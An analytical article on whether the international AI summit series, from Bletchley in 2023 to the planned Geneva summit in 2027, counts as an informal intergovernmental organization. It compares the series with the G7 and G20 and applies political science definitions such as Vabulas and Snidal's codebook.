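# The AI summit series as an informal intergovernmental organization

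## The AI summits, the G7 and the G20

The AI summits are international meetings where governments discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence with technology companies, researchers and civil society groups. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. Switzerland is preparing the fifth for June 2027 in Geneva, and the United Arab Emirates is to hold the sixth in 2028. The series has no founding treaty or permanent office to run it between meetings. Each host starts more or less afresh, setting up its own team and sending out its own invitations.

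That is an unusual but not a new way to run an international body. The leaders of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have met since the mid-1970s without a treaty or a headquarters. The leaders of the G20, which also includes China, India, Brazil and other large economies, have done the same since 2008. Political scientists call such forums informal intergovernmental organizations and have studied the G7 and the G20 most. Their findings may explain a good deal about the AI summits, or may apply poorly to them.

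### What a treaty and a secretariat do

Most well-known international organizations are based on a treaty, a written agreement that binds states under international law, and work through a secretariat, a permanent office with its own staff. For example, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, in The Hague, is based on the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in which every member "undertakes never under any circumstances" to develop, stockpile or use chemical weapons. The convention also sets the rules the organization needs to keep operating. States join by ratifying it, pay according to an agreed scale, and vote in a yearly conference. A state that wants to leave must give ninety days' notice and state its reasons. The secretariat, with about 500 staff, inspects chemical plants and collects the reports that members owe. It also keeps records of what members agreed, which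 remain available decades later, after the ministers who were present have left office.

An AI summit typically ends with a declaration that governments endorse but that does not bind them. The ministers' statement from the 2024 Seoul summit, reproduced in full in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), refers to binding treaty obligations as well as voluntary commitments. In the passage on AI and weapons, the ministers affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the chemical weapons convention, "in accordance with each state's obligations". Their language on AI itself is softer. They "recognize" a role for governments, "plan to" share test data and "look forward to" more collaboration.

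A host can also publish a chair's statement, a summary that nobody else has to approve. Britain did so on the last day at Bletchley. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records several ideas that participants had only discussed, including a rule that developers must prove a model safe before they deploy it. It also contains points that were priorities for Britain "beyond its role as Chair".

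### The summits since 2023

| Date | Host | Official title | Participating states | Level of attendance | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | Some leaders, many ministers | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | 10 countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' text; 27 and the EU the ministers' text | Leaders by video, ministers in person | Seoul Declaration; Seoul Ministerial Statement |
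| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India | AI Action Summit | Over 100 represented; about 60 endorsed the text | Leaders and ministers | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| 16–20 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | More than 100 expected beforehand | Leaders and ministers | New Delhi declaration |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit | Still to come | "High-level", according to the host | Still to come |
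| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | Still to come | Still to come | Still to come | Still to come |

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of 29 entries: 28 countries (including Britain) and the EU. Published counts disagree, starting with the British government's own. Its press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), first refers to 28 countries "including the US, EU and China" and a few lines later to 28 countries "as well as the EU". Ministers then told Parliament that "28 governments" had signed (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

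The rival figure of 28 comes from the guest list, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), which officials last updated the day before the meeting. It lists 27 governments, not including the host, and puts the European Commission in a separate group of multilateral organizations. Adding the Commission gives 28 invited participants, while adding Britain instead gives 28 countries. The guest list also includes New Zealand, which was missing from the original declaration, and omits Chile, which was in it. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024, almost a year after the summit, raising the number of endorsing countries to 29.

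Britain had announced only a "mini virtual summit" as the follow-up, which South Korea would co-host within six months. The Seoul summit was larger. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists a leaders' session on the first day, chaired jointly by President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, and a ministers' session on the second. China Daily reported that the leaders met by video and the ministers in person. The leaders' group was small and mostly made up of American allies: the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU.

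The group of countries that endorsed the Seoul ministers' text was about the size of the Bletchley group, but its composition differed. Brazil, China and Ireland had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are absent from the Seoul text, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. China's absence matters most because it and the United States develop the most powerful AI systems. No state had been expelled or admitted, since the group had no formal membership and a government took part in a text by endorsing it on the day.

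The Paris and New Delhi summits were larger than the one at Bletchley. According to the Paris statement, participants came from over 100 countries, though only about 60 countries endorsed it, and the United States and Britain did not. The figures for New Delhi are forecasts from before the event. *Abu Dhabi Crown Prince to lead UAE delegation at AI Impact Summit* (Khaleej Times, 2026) gave a figure of more than 100 countries, and according to *Do AI summits work?* (Chatham House, 2026), Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people. Britain counted roughly 150 representatives at Bletchley, but the two attendance figures are not comparable. Bletchley was a closed meeting, while New Delhi combined a leaders' summit with a trade exhibition, and most of the expected quarter-million would never have been in a room with a minister.

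The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) places the next summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and counts it as the fifth in the series. The dates had not changed as of late November 2026. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, as its delegate for the summit. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the cost at about six million Swiss francs. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that the summit will run back to back with AI for Good, a yearly event of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology.

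The Emirati role is a little less clear. *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, says the country will co-chair the Geneva summit and host the 2028 summit. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, spoke more generally of working with the Emirates when he announced the Geneva summit, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

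The series is only roughly annual, though people often call it annual. Britain announced at Bletchley that France would hold the next in-person summit in a year, but France held it after fifteen months. The gaps between summits so far have been about six and a half months, almost nine months and twelve months, and the gap before Geneva will be sixteen.

### One year in the G7 and the G20

The older forums follow a regular calendar. In the G7, one member takes over the presidency each 1 January and hosts the forum for a year. The presidency rotates in a fixed order: France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy and Canada. France held it in 2026 and the United States has it in 2027. The EU attends but does not take a turn.

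The G20 has more members than the G7 (19 countries, the EU and, since 2023, the African Union) and a looser rule for choosing hosts. The countries are divided into five groups, most of them regional. The groups take turns, and the countries within a group decide among themselves which of them will host. A G20 presidency begins on 1 December. The previous, current and next hosts work together as a troika to provide some continuity from year to year.

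The sherpas meet first. A sherpa is a leader's personal representative, usually a senior official from the leader's office. The name comes from the Himalayan guides who take climbers to a summit. The president's sherpa presents the year's priorities, and the group then meets several times to find out what each government wants and what it will refuse. Because sherpas can telephone their leaders directly, they can settle points on which ordinary diplomats would have to ask their governments for instructions.

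The sherpas may bring outsiders into this work without making them members. According to *Évian 2026* (2026), by the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, France involved Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea in preparing its 2026 summit at Évian-les-Bains, and invited Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Ukraine to a smaller part of the proceedings. The think tank sees this as a G7 of "flexible geometry", with a wider reach than before. The members were still the same seven countries and the EU.

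Finance ministers and central bank governors hold their own meetings, as do foreign ministers, and ministers for trade, health, energy or digital affairs meet when the country holding the presidency calls them. The G20 divides this work into a finance track, run by the finance ministries, and a sherpa track for nearly everything else, each with working groups of officials. Leaders draw on this work at the summit. At Évian, they had lunch on 17 June with about a dozen heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The commitments the leaders made there on protecting children online built on earlier work by the G7's digital ministers.

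The sherpas then negotiate the communiqué, the declaration that the leaders issue at the end of the summit. The president's sherpa circulates a first draft, and the others propose changes. Disputed wording goes into square brackets until the sherpas agree to keep, soften or delete it. The forum works by consensus, so a single determined government can keep a sentence out. The last round often runs through the night before the leaders meet, and any wording still in brackets goes to them. A president who expects the negotiations to fail can do without a single long communiqué, as Canada did in 2025 when it issued a chair's summary and a set of short joint statements on separate subjects.

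The leaders' meeting takes two or three days. They sit with few aides, talk more freely than in a larger hall, and use the breaks for business of their own. On the last evening of the Évian summit, at a state banquet in Versailles, Donald Trump and Iranian officials signed a memorandum that their governments had negotiated mostly outside the G7. After the summit, national ministries or other organizations take over the promises, since the G7 has no staff of its own. The Évian leaders, for example, looked to the International Monetary Fund and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy, to monitor industrial subsidies more closely. At the end of the year, the next member takes over the presidency and the process starts again.

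### How the two forums began

The G7 grew out of a private meeting in 1973, when the finance ministers of the United States, Britain, France and West Germany discussed the breakdown of fixed exchange rates in the White House library. By the middle of 1974 two of them, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing and Helmut Schmidt, were leading their countries and wanted the same kind of conversation among leaders. Giscard invited the leaders of the United States, Britain, West Germany, Japan and Italy to the château of Rambouillet, outside Paris, from 15 to 17 November 1975. Personal representatives prepared the meeting, as sherpas do now. The leaders discussed recession, oil, trade and currencies. France and the United States reached an understanding on currencies, which the member states of the International Monetary Fund turned into an amendment of its treaty over the next few years.

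Giscard had planned a single event. The leaders' declaration, fifteen short paragraphs long, set no date for another summit and created no body to prepare one. President Gerald Ford wanted a second meeting, so he invited the same countries to Puerto Rico in June 1976 and added Canada, making seven. The president of the European Commission first attended in London in 1977. By 1981 each of the seven had hosted once. The summit returned to France in 1982, and the members have kept the same order since by custom, though no treaty requires it.

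The G20 began as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors and later became a leaders' summit. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, the G7's finance ministers concluded that they could not steady world markets without the large emerging economies, and in 1999 they set up the wider group. It met once a year and attracted little notice. In the autumn of 2008, as banks failed on both sides of the Atlantic, President George W. Bush called the leaders of the same countries to Washington for 14 and 15 November. He could use the finance ministers' existing list to decide whom to invite, and their officials already knew one another. The leaders met again in London in April 2009 and in Pittsburgh that September, where they named the G20 the main forum for their economic cooperation. They held two summits in 2010 and have met yearly since.

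The governments at Bletchley, unlike those at Rambouillet, meant to hold a series of summits from the start. On the first day, the British government named South Korea and France as the next hosts. In the declaration, the governments looked forward to meeting again in 2024, but they did not decide who would belong to the series.

### What the AI summits have and what they lack

Like the G7, the AI summits change hosts with every meeting, and governments negotiate a declaration beforehand. Hosts have used negotiators of sherpa rank to do this, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo that drew on a workshop with organizers of the earlier summits. The series also has a rough substitute for the G20's troika, though it links two hosts at a time instead of three and is a habit rather than a rule. Britain, the past host, co-chaired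 Seoul; India, the next host, co-chaired Paris; and the Emirates say they will co-chair Geneva, a year before they host.

The AI summits have no agreed order of hosts, so no country is next in line if none volunteers. Velasco and colleagues call the present method ad hoc, and the Swiss case supports that description. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Federal Councillor Albert Rösti expressed Switzerland's interest in hosting, the Swiss government reported that June. In January 2026, according to the Swiss government's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), ministers in Bern said that Switzerland was willing to host and that the money was in place, but left the final decision to the New Delhi summit. Parmelin announced there three weeks later that Switzerland would host. Switzerland became host by volunteering and by working closely with India, the previous host.

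The series also has no fixed members. In a memo, Velasco and colleagues proposed a core group for the talks on advanced AI and suggested that the EU and fifteen countries, including China and the United States, might qualify. Only countries in the core group could have hosted, and the group would have chosen each host two years ahead. Switzerland is not on the suggested list, though it might have earned a place later under the memo's criteria. The series is still far from such a scheme, since Switzerland could simply volunteer to host.

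The AI summits also lack standing ministerial tracks. Ministers have met at the summits, as they did in Seoul, but AI ministers hold no regular meetings to prepare for the next summit and follow up on the last. The closest thing to continuous work is technical, and consists of an international scientific report on AI safety, which the Bletchley participants agreed to support, and a network of government institutes that test AI systems. At the start of 2025, the network included nine countries and the EU, but not China.

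How much these gaps matter depends partly on the age of the series. The AI summits have met four times. After its own fourth summit, in Bonn in 1978, the G7 had not yet completed a round of hosts, and its finance ministers would not meet regularly as a seven until 1986. The lack of ministerial tracks is therefore weak evidence that the AI series differs in kind from the G7. The lack of a fixed membership is stronger evidence. By 1978 the same seven countries had met three years running and each could expect to attend the next summit, so they could rotate the hosting and draft with a settled group of people. The AI series had no list of members fifteen months after Bletchley, when it had held three summits, and it still had none after the fourth, in New Delhi.

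## What an informal intergovernmental organization is, and whether the AI summits are one

Whether the AI summits belong with the G7 and the G20 depends on what counts as an informal intergovernmental organization. The summits' lack of a membership list does not settle the question, because the definition that started this line of research is quite flexible about membership. That definition, from *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal 2020), has three criteria. The body must be a high-level association of three or more states. Its members must explicitly share expectations about what they are doing together, without a treaty. They must also hold recurring meetings without a secretariat or other permanent office.

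One of their examples is the Missile Technology Control Regime. Its 35 member states meet regularly and apply a common export policy to a detailed list of missile parts and technology. No treaty obliges them to do so, and the regime has no headquarters.

### The three criteria

"High-level" refers to people who can make political commitments for their governments, such as heads of government, ministers and ambassadors. Central bank governors also count, because authority matters more than title. A representative's authority can matter less in a formal organization, because a state joins by ratifying the treaty and remains a member even if it sends a junior official to the yearly meeting. Without a treaty, a state takes part only through its representative, who therefore needs enough authority at home to make commitments for it.

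Vabulas and Snidal accept almost any text as evidence of members' shared expectations, including a press release, joint statement, memorandum of understanding or declaration, provided it creates no legal duty. An early draft of their work, *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal 2011), also accepted unspoken understandings and counted bodies with only two members.

The meetings must be recurrent, but they need not follow a timetable. The great powers of the Concert of Europe, the oldest body that Vabulas and Snidal identified, met only when they saw a need. Members usually leave the work of arranging meetings and circulating papers to one of their number. Australia and France host the yearly meetings of the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The G20 relies on whichever country holds the presidency.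 The definition allows such arrangements but rules out an office that could begin to act independently of the governments that set it up.

Political scientists have not always defined intergovernmental organizations this way. According to Vabulas and Snidal, Michael Wallace and David Singer argued in 1970 that a series of conferences was not a true organization if its staff stopped working between meetings. Neither the G7 nor the AI summits would qualify by that standard.

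### The spectrum of institutions

Formal and informal organizations both lie towards the middle of a scale that runs from anarchy, in which states deal with one another with almost no institutions, to a supranational organization with powers close to those of a strong national government. The 2011 draft by Vabulas and Snidal places informal organizations between shared norms and formal organizations, and compares them with a neighbourhood club whose members meet regularly to swap information or plan something together and see no need for a constitution. It places the G8 (the G7's name while Russia was a member) near the most organized end of the informal group, because the summits follow a set routine and the sherpas observe strict habits.

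Both categories are ideal types, simplified models that real cases fit more or less closely. Each of the three criteria is a matter of degree. Secretariats, for example, vary greatly in size. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization had nine full-time employees in 2011, and the commission that manages Atlantic tuna had 27, while the United Nations employed thousands.

Some bodies meet one criterion of a formal organization but not another. The Asia/Pacific Group, which works against money laundering, has a secretariat but no treaty. The Eurogroup, in which the finance ministers of the euro countries meet, has had a basis in EU treaty law since 2009 but has no secretariat. Vabulas and Snidal exclude both because they record only bodies that lack both a treaty and a secretariat. They accepted 149 bodies and published a longer list of close calls they rejected, with 235 entries according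 to the article and 250 according to its appendix. The AI summits are therefore not unusual in fitting the definition awkwardly.

### Arrangements that fall outside the definition

| Arrangement | Example | Why it does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| One-off conference | Potsdam Conference, 1945 | The leaders met for one occasion and founded no lasting forum of their own |
| Network of technical officials | Pacific Islands, Australia and New Zealand Electoral Administrators Network | Election administrators cannot set policy for their governments |
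| Public-private partnership | World Economic Forum | States are not the primary members |
| Bloc inside a formal body | Friends of Fish | Its members bargain together within the World Trade Organization |
| One state's foreign-policy initiative | Belt and Road Forum | China runs it as part of its own foreign policy |

Researchers draw some of these boundaries differently. Vabulas and Snidal's 2011 draft used the Basel Committee, in which officials set standards for banking supervision, as an example of an informal intergovernmental organization. In *Informality in Global Governance*, Abbott and Biersteker class it as a network of regulators. By 2020 Vabulas and Snidal had decided that banking supervisors were too junior to count, and they excluded a similar conference of supervisors for that reason.

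Repeated meetings alone do not make an informal intergovernmental organization. Governments held several international monetary conferences in the nineteenth century, but Vabulas and Snidal exclude them because the governments met for the specific task of negotiating international monetary rules and would have stopped once it was done. A body can qualify even if one state created it. The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, and it counts because many other governments joined and each decides for itself whether to take part in an operation. The Belt and Road Forum does not count because the relationship is between China and its guests.

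Public-private arrangements matter more for AI than for most subjects, since companies build the systems that governments are meeting to discuss. Abbott and Biersteker describe these arrangements as states working with businesses and non-governmental organizations to combine their knowledge, resources and legitimacy. They count 559 such arrangements in 2014, compared with 82 informal intergovernmental organizations. The 1990 counts were 74 and 28.

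### Non-binding texts and collective decisions

An informal organization is a group that meets. It is easily confused with soft law, the usual name for written commitments that are not legally binding. Soft law can be a declaration issued at a one-off conference by leaders who never meet again, or a formal organization's recommendations, which its members may ignore. The members of an informal organization can also sign a binding treaty with each other, though, as the 2011 draft notes, they would have to renegotiate it among themselves whenever it needed changing, since no standing legal framework would do this for them.

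Chatham House describes international efforts to govern AI so far as limited, non-binding and based on principles. This fairly describes the summit declarations, but it does not establish whether the summits form an organization, because the Bletchley Declaration would be soft law even if nobody had met again in Seoul.

Governments can also decide things together without handing power to anyone, though people often assume they can't. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes delegation, in which states give a task to an international agent, from pooling, in which they decide jointly in a collective body. Pooling raises the question of whether each state keeps its veto. Members of the chemical weapons organization in The Hague do both, pooling authority in its yearly conference and delegating tasks to its inspectors.

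Snidal and Vabulas (2024) apply the distinction to informal organizations in *Soft Pooling*, arguing that governments in the G7 or the G20 pool decisions without delegating any. The leaders reach a consensus and put it in a declaration. The declaration binds them politically, because each has given their word in front of the others, but it creates no legal obligation and no agent to enforce it. A rotating chair helps members avoid delegating, because they don't have to appoint a secretariat.

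The AI summits fit the delegation part of this account better than the pooling part. G7 leaders have to bargain until everyone accepts the communiqué, whereas in Paris the other countries went ahead without the United States and Britain. Each government in effect decided whether to sign a text, which is a weaker form of joint decision than agreeing on one. A few summit decisions look more collective, such as the support at Bletchley for an international scientific report and the choice in New Delhi of Switzerland as the next host.

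### The dataset of 149 bodies

Vabulas and Snidal built a dataset called IIGO 2.0 to find out how common informal intergovernmental organizations are. They started with the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, a directory of non-profit international bodies of every kind, and picked out those that met the three criteria. They excluded many because no senior officials attended. They then went through lists of military alliances and global summits, followed references from one body to another (from the G7 to the G20, for example), searched diplomatic sources and asked experts. In total, they found 149 bodies founded since 1815.

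Vabulas and Snidal do not claim to have found every informal organization. A forum with no office may leave few records, and they warn that the dataset may favour bodies that are well established, have a website, come from rich countries or have many members. Following references also makes it easier to find bodies that mention one another. Only three bodies in the dataset date from the nineteenth century. Others from that period may be missing, though they think the number was small because ministers could not easily meet repeatedly before modern transport.

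Vabulas and Snidal's most striking result is that about 32% of informal organizations deal mainly with security, against 4% of formal ones. A further 25% of informal organizations cover broad political questions, against 14% of formal ones. Vabulas and Snidal put each body in a single category according to what it does most, and they count wide-ranging bodies as political, so the 32% excludes forums that discuss security along with many other subjects. Abbott and Biersteker report that 60% of informal intergovernmental organizations address security when each body can be counted under several subjects. The two percentages are compatible because many forums discuss security without specializing in it.

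The definition probably accounts for part of the contrast with formal organizations. Vabulas and Snidal require ministers or leaders to take part, which excludes dozens of non-binding bodies in which officials set standards for auditing, measurement or finance. But the standard list of formal organizations they use for comparison includes bodies run by delegates from ministries and agencies. Applying the seniority requirement to only one group will tend to raise security's share of that group, because leaders tend to handle security themselves. I would be surprised if this explained the whole gap of 28 percentage points, but it means the 32% doesn't purely reflect what governments prefer.

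The dataset describes organizations as they were in 2017, six years before the Bletchley summit, so it does not include the AI summits. They would probably belong in its political category. The first summit, on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems, could reasonably be classed under security, but the Paris agenda also included the future of work, innovation and culture.

### Applying the coding rules to the AI summits

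Vabulas and Snidal published a codebook with the dataset, explaining how they decided difficult cases. It is detailed enough to apply to a body they never coded. The AI summits easily meet the criterion of having no treaty, since none has rested on one, but the other criteria need more care.

Companies may attend an informal intergovernmental organization as observers, or even belong to it, as long as the relationship remains one between governments. They have been unusually prominent at the AI summits. Velasco and colleagues consider the key outcome of the Seoul summit to be the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises by companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. In *The AI Summit Series*, Velasco argues that inviting companies and civil society should be one of the series' defining traits. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, by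 the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups and academics, likens the summits to trade shows.

Even so, governments have hosted every summit, and only governments have endorsed the declarations. The companies in Seoul made their promises in a separate document. Holding a trade fair alongside a meeting of ministers does not make the meeting a public-private partnership. That classification could change if companies gained a formal say over the agenda. Velasco and colleagues proposed adding the leading AI companies to the core group, or making them observers if only countries could be members.

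The codebook requires senior representatives to attend some of the meetings regularly, but lower-level officials may come too. This is more lenient than the view of Velasco and colleagues, who complain that some countries send heads of state to the summits while others send lower-level officials, and who cite the G20 as a forum with clearer expectations. The AI summits easily meet the codebook's requirement. At Bletchley, ministers met on the first day, and on the second day a smaller group of leaders agreed a separate statement on safety testing. The network of government institutes that test AI systems would probably fail the requirement if coded separately, because its work is technical.

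Membership is the hardest test. Under the codebook, a state counts as a member if it attends, shares in the group's activities and is generally expected to take part. Membership may fluctuate between meetings, although most informal organizations have a fairly stable membership or grow slowly. The AI summits grew much faster. The countries endorsing the summit texts have also changed. China did not endorse the Seoul ministers' text and the United States did not endorse the Paris one, but both are among the more than 90 countries that, according to the Global Network Initiative, signed the New Delhi declaration. A researcher recording the number of members in the dataset would have to choose between several defensible figures.

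The AI summits meet the membership requirement, but their membership is much looser than that of the G7 or the G20. The host decides whom to invite, and no country has a right to return. An older version of the definition would arguably have ruled the summits out, because it excluded conference series whose participants were guests at a discussion and not members of an organization. The 2020 codebook does not repeat this exclusion, and it explicitly allows membership to fluctuate. Many of the same governments have also kept attending. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, published before the Paris summit by the AI policy research institute GovAI, called the series the only AI forum that had involved both the United States and China from the start.

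**A shared and open-ended purpose.** The nineteenth-century monetary conferences did not meet this criterion because the governments had a limited job to finish, whereas the AI summits have no such limit. It is less obvious that the summits' purpose is shared. Velasco and colleagues observe that each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. The official titles also moved from safety to action to impact. The participants have consistently shared only an expectation that senior officials should meet to discuss how to govern AI. The declarations are enough to establish that shared expectation under the codebook, which accepts a statement of common goals as evidence.

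Vabulas and Snidal exclude the "Asian Tigers", a label for several fast-growing economies, because outsiders cannot create a group by naming it. "AI summit series" is largely a researchers' phrase, so evidence of a group has to come from the governments. They said in the Bletchley Declaration that they looked forward to meeting again, and the Swiss government calls Geneva the fifth summit in the series. The expectation of further meetings has also become firmer. GovAI still listed securing the future of the series among the aims for Paris, but governments have now announced hosts through 2028.

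Four different governments have hosted the four AI summits so far, and two more are preparing to host. If Britain had hosted all four, the series would be hard to tell apart from a British foreign-policy initiative. Any single summit looks rather like the Belt and Road Forum, since one government chooses the theme, sends the invitations and takes the credit. Britain's role in starting the series does not disqualify it as an informal intergovernmental organization, any more than the American role in starting the Proliferation Security Initiative disqualified that one.

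**Changing names.** The codebook treats successive bodies as one if they cover the same general issues, share some members and do not exist at the same time. Vabulas and Snidal use this rule to combine the G22, the G33 and the G20 in a single record. The four AI summits meet all three conditions, since each followed the last and all dealt with AI. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from MP-IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, calls all of them "Global AI Safety Summits", although only the first had that title.

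**Staff.** The series would be disqualified if it had a secretariat with its own premises and a permanent address, or permanent staff it had hired itself, but not if it used staff on loan from member governments. Vabulas and Snidal even treat a temporary secretariat run by a rotating host as a sign that a body is informal. Velasco and colleagues, in an update of their memo from July 2026, write that the series still relies on an "ad hoc secretariat", which fits that description. Outsiders have volunteered to do some of the work of a permanent office. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that includes companies and civil society groups, promises in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* to track progress on past and future summit commitments.

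The office behind the International AI Safety Report is harder to classify because work on the report continues between summits. The closest comparison in the codebook is the Global Forum on Migration and Development, which has a small support unit in Geneva hosted by the International Organization for Migration. The forum still counts as informal because the unit provides administrative help and the host organization has no influence over the forum. By the same reasoning, the report's office would count against classifying the AI summits as informal only if it were a permanent part of the series with its own staff and did more than support the governments' meetings. It is still unclear whether the office meets that description, which depends on who employs the staff and on what terms. An office that only coordinates a scientific report would be quite different from a secretariat that runs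 the summits.

Under Vabulas and Snidal's definition, the AI summit series is an informal intergovernmental organization, though a marginal one. It clearly lacks a treaty, it has met repeatedly at a senior level, and nothing set up so far amounts to a secretariat. A researcher would record 2023 as its first year. The doubt is about its membership, and someone who gave more weight to the difference between members and guests could reasonably put the series on the list of close calls.

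### The broader definition

Other researchers put less weight on secretariats. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, describes informal organizations as bodies that share many features of formal ones but typically lack their large bureaucracies and firm basis in international law. His examples are the G20, Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. APEC has a secretariat in Singapore, so it does not meet Vabulas and Snidal's third criterion. It also has some of the legal privileges of a formal organization there.

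In later work, Roger and Rowan classify an organization as formal if states founded it with a binding agreement and informal if they used a non-binding one, however many staff it has. They also include bodies created by ministries and agencies below cabinet level. This gives them 260 informal organizations founded since 1925. Their definition can conflict with that of Vabulas and Snidal, who treat the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe as an informal forum that became formal. Under Roger and Rowan's definition it is still informal, because its charter does not legally bind its members.

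The choice of definition depends on what a researcher wants to explain. Vabulas and Snidal are interested in how governments cooperate without creating a bureaucracy that might escape their control, so whether an organization has a secretariat matters to them. The broader definition suits legal questions, such as whether a government needs its parliament's approval to join.

The AI summits do worse on the broader test. A non-binding basis is enough to make an organization informal, but the body must first qualify as an organization, which is a fairly demanding threshold. It must have an identity of its own, members who convene regularly, at least two internal bodies, such as a plenary and a committee, and people with distinct roles. It must also have stable procedures for making decisions and produce some collective output. BRICS, the group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South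 Africa, passes without a secretariat because it has yearly summits, committees on particular subjects, a chair and settled decision-making rules.

The AI summits have the required output, each has had a chair, and they are reasonably clearly a separate body. But they have no settled members, no standing committees and no fixed procedure, even for choosing the next host. The sessions for leaders and ministers might count as two internal bodies on a generous reading, although each host decides how to arrange them. On the evidence up to the New Delhi summit, the series falls just short of being an organization in this sense and is better described as a recurring conference.

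If the governments agreed, without a treaty, on a core membership, rules for choosing hosts and a small permanent secretariat, the series would pass the broader test, which it now fails. Vabulas and Snidal would then have to remove it from their list of purely informal organizations.

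## Why governments choose a forum without a treaty or secretariat

When Britain announced in June 2023 that it would hold an AI summit, the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, was already hosting negotiations on an AI treaty. Britain and the United States were both taking part. Governments therefore had some choice about how to work together on AI, and those that met at Bletchley began a series of meetings that was not based on a treaty.

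Political scientists have four main explanations for why governments choose a forum without a treaty or secretariat. Governments may pick the form that suits the problem, or the one that causes them the least trouble at home. They may be responding to a change in the balance of power, or informal meetings may have become much easier to hold.

### Matching the forum to the problem

The most common explanation is functional, meaning that governments choose a type of organization for what it does well. It assumes that problems differ in how urgent and uncertain they are, and in how much a country could gain by cheating. It also assumes that formal and informal organizations are good at different things, and that governments understand both sets of differences well enough to choose sensibly. If all this is true, organizations that deal with similar problems should look alike.

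Charles Lipson made the argument for individual agreements in 1991, when he asked why governments so often settle for a joint statement or an oral bargain. According to Vabulas and Snidal's 2011 draft, he thought that informal agreements were quick to conclude, easy to change and less exposed to opposition at home. He also saw that a government can easily abandon an informal agreement, and that avoiding a ratification debate means losing a chance to win public support.

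In 2000 Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal extended this reasoning to hard and soft law, treating hardness as a matter of degree. A commitment is harder if it is more binding, if its wording is more precise, or if it gives a court or other body authority to interpret and enforce it. Soft law can be enough when no government gains much by cheating. Countries that have agreed on a common technical standard, for example, usually have little reason to depart from it, but a country that has promised to limit its weapons may have a strong reason to cheat, so the others will want inspectors.

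*Organization without delegation* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2013) applies the argument to whole organizations and gives six reasons for choosing an informal one, each with a drawback.

| What a government gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Flexibility to change course | Firm promises from other governments, which can change course just as easily |
| Protection of its sovereignty | A neutral body that could check on other members |
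| Close control of information | Public scrutiny, and the support that an open debate can build |
| Lower short-term transaction costs, and so more speed | Savings later on, since members must keep renegotiating |
| Minimal bureaucracy | Staff who could run programmes and help poorer members |
| Room to manoeuvre in a crisis | Settled procedures for routine work afterwards |

Transaction costs are the costs of reaching and running an agreement, such as officials' time, travel and legal drafting. Avoiding a treaty may lower these costs only in the short term, because a treaty takes time and money to negotiate but can save its members from arguing about the same questions every year.

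E-International Relations' *Low-Cost Institutions* points out that informal forums offer many of the benefits of treaty organizations, sometimes in a weaker form. For example, officials still get to know one another, and governments still learn roughly what to expect from each other. Vabulas and Snidal assume that governments will choose the weaker institution whenever it is good enough.

Governments can also use formal and informal organizations together. G8 leaders often settled a common position before a meeting of the International Monetary Fund, which had the staff and legal powers to carry it out. This informal forum complemented the Fund for the G8 countries, but it looked more like a substitute to the Fund's other members, since a few powerful countries had already made the decision elsewhere.

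### Two problems with the functional explanation

Organizations that deal with the same problem can differ in form. Roger observes that bodies working on money laundering, banking or measurement standards are formal in some regions and informal in others.

He also tested the functional explanation on 90 organizations that 25 OECD members, mostly rich democracies, founded among themselves between 1950 and 2005. As predicted, organizations were less likely to be informal where members had more to gain from cheating. Urgency, uncertainty and the range of subjects made no clear difference. Contrary to the prediction that a need for secrecy favors informality, organizations that dealt with sensitive subjects were somewhat less likely to be informal.

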